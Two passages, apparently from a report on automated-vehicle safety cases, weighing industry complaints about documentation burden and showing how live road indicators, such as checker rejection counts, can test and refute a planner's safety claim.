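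The complaint about paperwork is also partly justified. The Alliance argues that extensive documentation can freeze specifications and slow improvements, and that no country yet has the capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the GTR. The group represents the companies that would have to do the work, but the 150 sub-cases for AV2.0 suggest that the burden is real. Chen and colleagues plan to generate their diagrams automatically, which would save drawing time but not strengthen the evidence. Developers would do better to spend most of their effort on the few claims that carry most of the risk, such as the one about shared detections.

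Live indicators guard against both problems because engineers can use them to test the safety case against events on the road. The planner claim in the worked argument, one unsafe proposal per 1,000 encounters, amounts to about five per million miles. Suppose engineers sort the checker's rejections and find 12 justified ones in the first million miles. If the planner claim were true, a count of 12 or more would occur less than 1% of the time. At the observed rate, the same formula gives one collision in about 21,000 encounters, so the top claim no longer holds, even if the checker caught all 12 and nobody was hurt.
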